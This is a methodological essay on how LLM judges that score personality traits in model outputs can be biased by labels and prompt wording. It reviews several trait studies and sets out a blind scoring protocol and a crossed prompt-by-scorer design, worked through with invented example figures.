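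Gemini classed both versions mainly as introverted, although the extroverted one wrote longer answers and used emojis in every conversation. The reasons it gave most often, such as "detailed explanation" and "analytical", describe an expert more than an introvert. The label "Poetry Specialist" may have caused this, but the researchers did not run the judge without it. Explaining a Victorian poem is also bookish, whoever does it. A second program, which did not see the label, also gave both versions low scores for extraversion. It was trained on Reddit comments by far more introverts than extroverts, so its scores only weakly support Gemini's, but they do suggest that the label was not the only cause.

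The prompts for the two versions differed in more than personality, since only the introvert's prompt asked it to quote lines as evidence without much repetition. Both prompts called the expert friendly, which may explain a result that puzzled the researchers: the judge mentioned friendliness even more often for the introvert.

A direct test would repeat the "organic" hens experiment with text. Researchers could have a judge score 200 replies for warmth three times each: with no label, with a sentence describing the writer as an assistant trained to be warm, and with one describing it as trained to be blunt. If a label moves scores by 0.2 points on average, and the change varies between replies with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 ÷ √200, or about 0.06, so a test of this size would easily detect the effect.

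Removing the label may not be enough, because a judge may favour text that resembles its own. For this reason, Nagao and colleagues and Jayakumar and colleagues both chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the text. In the study of 162 people, GPT-5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.48 for work done with Anthropic's models but only 0.18 for work done with models from OpenAI, its own developer. The comparison used a subsample, and the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, a judge that agrees with people about one company's text may not agree with them about another's.

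### What researchers tell their judges

Researchers usually publish their judges' prompts, so anyone can check how blind a judge was.

| Study | What the judge received besides the text | What the prompt left out |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, comparison of methods | The question, the name of the trait, what to look for, and that a higher score means more of it | Which method produced the text |
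| Zhang and colleagues | The question, the name of the trait, the scoring direction, and a description of behaviour for each score | Which character the model was playing |
| Nagao and colleagues | The speaker's role, the other speaker's lines, and definitions of five traits | The trait and style that the researchers had assigned |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | That the text came from a poetry specialist, and a definition of extraversion | Which of the two versions wrote it |

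Two of these prompts also tell the judge to be impartial or unbiased. This is like telling owners in the dog pointing task not to influence their dogs, and it is no substitute for hiding the information from the judge.

Feng and colleagues changed a model's personality by steering, which means adding a set of numbers to its internal activity while it writes. The judge then rated how strongly the text showed the intended trait. They told the judge both the trait and the scoring direction. A judge inclined to find whatever trait the prompt names would raise every method's score. This bias would largely cancel out in comparisons between methods, but it would inflate the score of 9.60 out of 10 that they reported for their own method.

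The wording of the scoring rules can also favour the expected result. Feng and colleagues had one model use the same description of each trait to write the prompts that brought the trait out, the questions to ask and the rules for scoring the answers. A model pushed towards the language of the description will then do well on rules written in the same language. In the study by Nagao and colleagues, four of the judge's five trait definitions shared at least one adjective with the matching instruction. The instruction for high conscientiousness, for example, described the model as organised and reliable, and both words reappeared in the judge's definition. A model could therefore earn a higher score by repeating its instructions.

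Their prompt to the judge also described the speaker in the shop dialogues as "a salesperson" or "a customer", although the speaker's role was one of the things under study. A judge that associates sales staff with being organised might have added to the measured effect of role on conscientiousness. The prompt could easily have called the speakers A and B, though a conversation about buying a microwave would still have revealed their roles.

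Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that LLM judges can score traits as people do. They took 200 responses, 20 for each of ten traits, that a model wrote under four strengths of steering. Three human experts and two LLM judges scored the responses on the same scale without seeing the steering strength or one another's scores. For every trait, each LLM judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.87 or higher.

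These scorers were blind to the strength of the steering but not to its target, because the trait they scored was always the one that the researchers had tried to strengthen or weaken. The four strengths also made some of the scoring easy. In the main experiment, text steered away from nervousness averaged 6.6 out of 100 for nervousness, and text steered strongly towards it averaged 96.8. Almost any reader would put such texts in the right order, which is enough to produce a high correlation. A stricter check would compare people and judges on texts written at a single strength, where the differences are as subtle as they usually are between two ordinary models. Because none of the scorers saw a misleading label, we can't tell from their agreement how much a label would have changed their scores.

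Zhang and colleagues wrote the most careful prompt of the four. Their judge compares each answer with five descriptions of behaviour. For one question about assertiveness, the lowest-scoring description is of someone who almost never states a view and follows others, and the highest is of someone who keeps pushing for a preferred course when people disagree. The judge must quote three to five passages as evidence, look for signs that the answer falls short of a high score, and ignore length and vivid writing. The descriptions are specific enough that the prompt could have left out the word "assertiveness".

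The prompt does not name the character, but the answer may reveal who it is. One of the paper's examples is Sheldon Cooper, a physicist in a television comedy. If an answer mentions his laboratory and his favourite seat on the sofa, a judge trained on thousands of pages about the programme could base its score on Sheldon's reputation instead of the answer.

### A blind protocol for text

Suppose a team believes a new version of an assistant is warmer than the old one. The team sends the same 100 requests to both versions and gets 200 replies. It could score them blind as follows.

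1. Write the rubric first. Someone who has not seen the prompts describes what a reply would have to do to earn each score. A reply might get 1 if it ignores the fact that the user is upset, 3 if it mentions this in passing, and 5 if it changes its advice to take account of it. The team also chooses the judge, its instructions and the rules for dropping replies, using other text to try them out.

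2. Strip out what identifies the source. A program removes the names of models and companies, words that describe the assigned character, and sentences that echo the prompt, such as "As a caring assistant, I...". It applies the same rules to both versions and records what it removed. If it removes 40 sentences from one version and two from the other, the team should report that.

3. Number the replies at random, shuffle them and add decoys. Some decoys can be replies by people or by unrelated models, and others can be deliberately cold. Without them, a scorer who learns that the study is about warmth may assume that every reply came from a warm assistant. Including some replies twice shows how consistent the scorer is.

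4. Send each reply alone. The judge starts a new conversation each time, so that one reply can't affect the score of the next. If a reply makes no sense without the user's request, the judge can score it first alone and then again with the request, and the team keeps both scores.

5. Ask about behaviour, and ask about more than one thing. If the form also covers clarity, formality and humour, the scorer has less reason to guess which one the team cares about. The judge should quote its evidence, because a simple text search will catch any quotation that it has invented.

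6. Score each reply several times, with more than one judge. Averaging reduces random error. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their judge with two others, their correlations changed by only about 0.02 on average. That is reassuring about the choice of judge, but models trained on similar text may share assumptions, as coders with the same teacher do.

7. Have people score a random sample under the same conditions. At least two people should score each reply, so that the team can calculate their agreement with kappa or an intraclass correlation. The team should also work out the difference between the two versions from the human scores alone. A judge can correlate well with people overall and still favour one version.

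8. Ask the scorers to guess which version wrote each reply, as the shelter's coder guessed which dogs had been sprayed. For text there is a useful extra check. The team can include replies to requests that leave no room for warmth, such as converting a recipe to grams. If scorers can identify the version from those, something about its style gives it away, and the other replies probably contain the same clue.

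Step 7 matters because judges and models may have more in common with each other than either has with people. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Juan Manuel Contreras, who found that models' descriptions of themselves and LLM judges' scores can share variation that is absent from human ratings. The questionnaire and the judge would then seem to confirm each other, and only the human scores would reveal the problem.

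### What stripping can destroy

Some features that identify a text's source are also evidence of the trait. In the poetry study, a human linguist singled out emojis as a clear sign of personality in one sample answer. A program that deleted emojis because they reveal which version wrote the text would delete some of the best evidence of extraversion. Wording poses the same problem. "I am an anxious person" may only repeat the prompt, but a speaker who asks three times whether the plan is safe is behaving anxiously. The program should remove the statement and keep the repeated questions, but a list of banned words can't always distinguish them.

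Having another model rewrite every reply in plain prose would hide the source more thoroughly, but it would also remove much of what the scorers are supposed to judge, and might replace it with the rewriting model's own style. Cutting all replies to the same length would similarly hide a difference the scorers should see if one version is more talkative.

If "[removed]" appears mostly in replies to prompts that described a character, scorers will soon learn that it marks those replies. The program that removes identifying phrases can close up the text where that leaves a complete sentence, or cut a few harmless phrases from the other replies so that both groups have gaps.

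It helps to score the replies both before and after stripping. Suppose the new version seems warmer by 0.5 points with the full text and by 0.2 with the stripped text. The 0.3 difference came from the deleted passages, which could contain real warmth or information about the source. Someone can then sort those passages into echoes of the prompt, names and ordinary friendly remarks. If most are friendly remarks, the program deleted too much and the larger figure is probably nearer the truth. The team should set the sorting rules before anyone sees which passages came from which version.

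### Crossing the prompt with the scorer

Researchers can measure cueing and scoring bias together with a crossed design, which tests every combination of prompt and scorer knowledge. Morabito and colleagues likewise crossed three levels of true ability with three levels of advertised ability.

The team with the new assistant could use two kinds of prompt. A neutral one contains only the user's request, while a cued one adds that the assistant is known for its warmth. Some scorers are blind, and others know that the replies come from the new, warmer version. With a neutral prompt and a blind scorer, the old version gets an average of 3.0 on a five-point scale, which serves as the baseline. These invented figures show how far the new version exceeds it:

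| | Blind scorer | Informed scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cued prompt | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Reading down the first column, the cue adds 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Reading across the first row, the scorer's knowledge adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The largest figure is then the sum of the parts:

0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1

A team that used only the cued prompt and the informed scorer would report a gain of 1.1, more than five times the 0.2 found with a neutral prompt and a blinded scorer. Blinding the scorer alone would reduce the reported gain to 0.7, most of which would still come from cueing. Even the 0.2 is only an estimate, since a neutral prompt can contain cues too.

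The exaggeration here depends on comparing every figure with the old version's score under the best conditions. This can easily happen, for example when a team takes that score from an earlier report. If the team instead tests the old version under all four conditions, only the distortion that favours the new version remains.

In this example the two distortions simply add up. When the effect of one depends on the other, statisticians call it an interaction, and the four figures are enough to calculate it:

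interaction = 1.1 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0

Suppose the bottom right figure were 1.5. The informed scorer would then add 0.4 to replies from neutral prompts but 0.8 to replies from cued ones, an interaction of 0.4. That could happen if the cue produced many mildly friendly phrases that a sympathetic scorer would count as warmth and a blind scorer would not. If the figure were 0.8, the informed scorer would add only 0.1 to the cued replies, an interaction of −0.3, perhaps because those replies were so plainly warm that everyone gave them high scores. In either case, no single number would describe the scoring bias, so the team would have to report all four figures.

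Interactions do occur in this kind of research. When Nagao and colleagues left the style of the dialogue open and varied only the assigned trait and the role, the instruction to be extraverted had about the same effect in every role, but for conscientiousness the interaction between instruction and role explained 20 per cent of the variation in scores, more than the instruction (13 per cent) or the role (17 per cent) did alone. Both factors were parts of the prompt, however, and none of the four trait studies varied what the judge knew about the source.

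A crossed design takes less work with text than with animals, because scorers who see the source label and scorers who don't can score the same replies. An LLM judge can score a reply with and without the label in separate conversations. A person can't forget the label after seeing it, so the team must either use different people for the two conditions or have everyone score blind first.

Interactions are harder to measure than the separate effects. Suppose each of the four conditions has its own 100 replies, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the cue's effect, averaged over both kinds of scorer, is 0.1, but the standard error of the interaction is 0.2. An interaction of 0.4 would be barely distinguishable from chance, and measuring it as precisely as the cue's effect would take four times as many replies. Giving the same replies to both kinds of scorer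 reduces this error, because differences between the replies cancel out.
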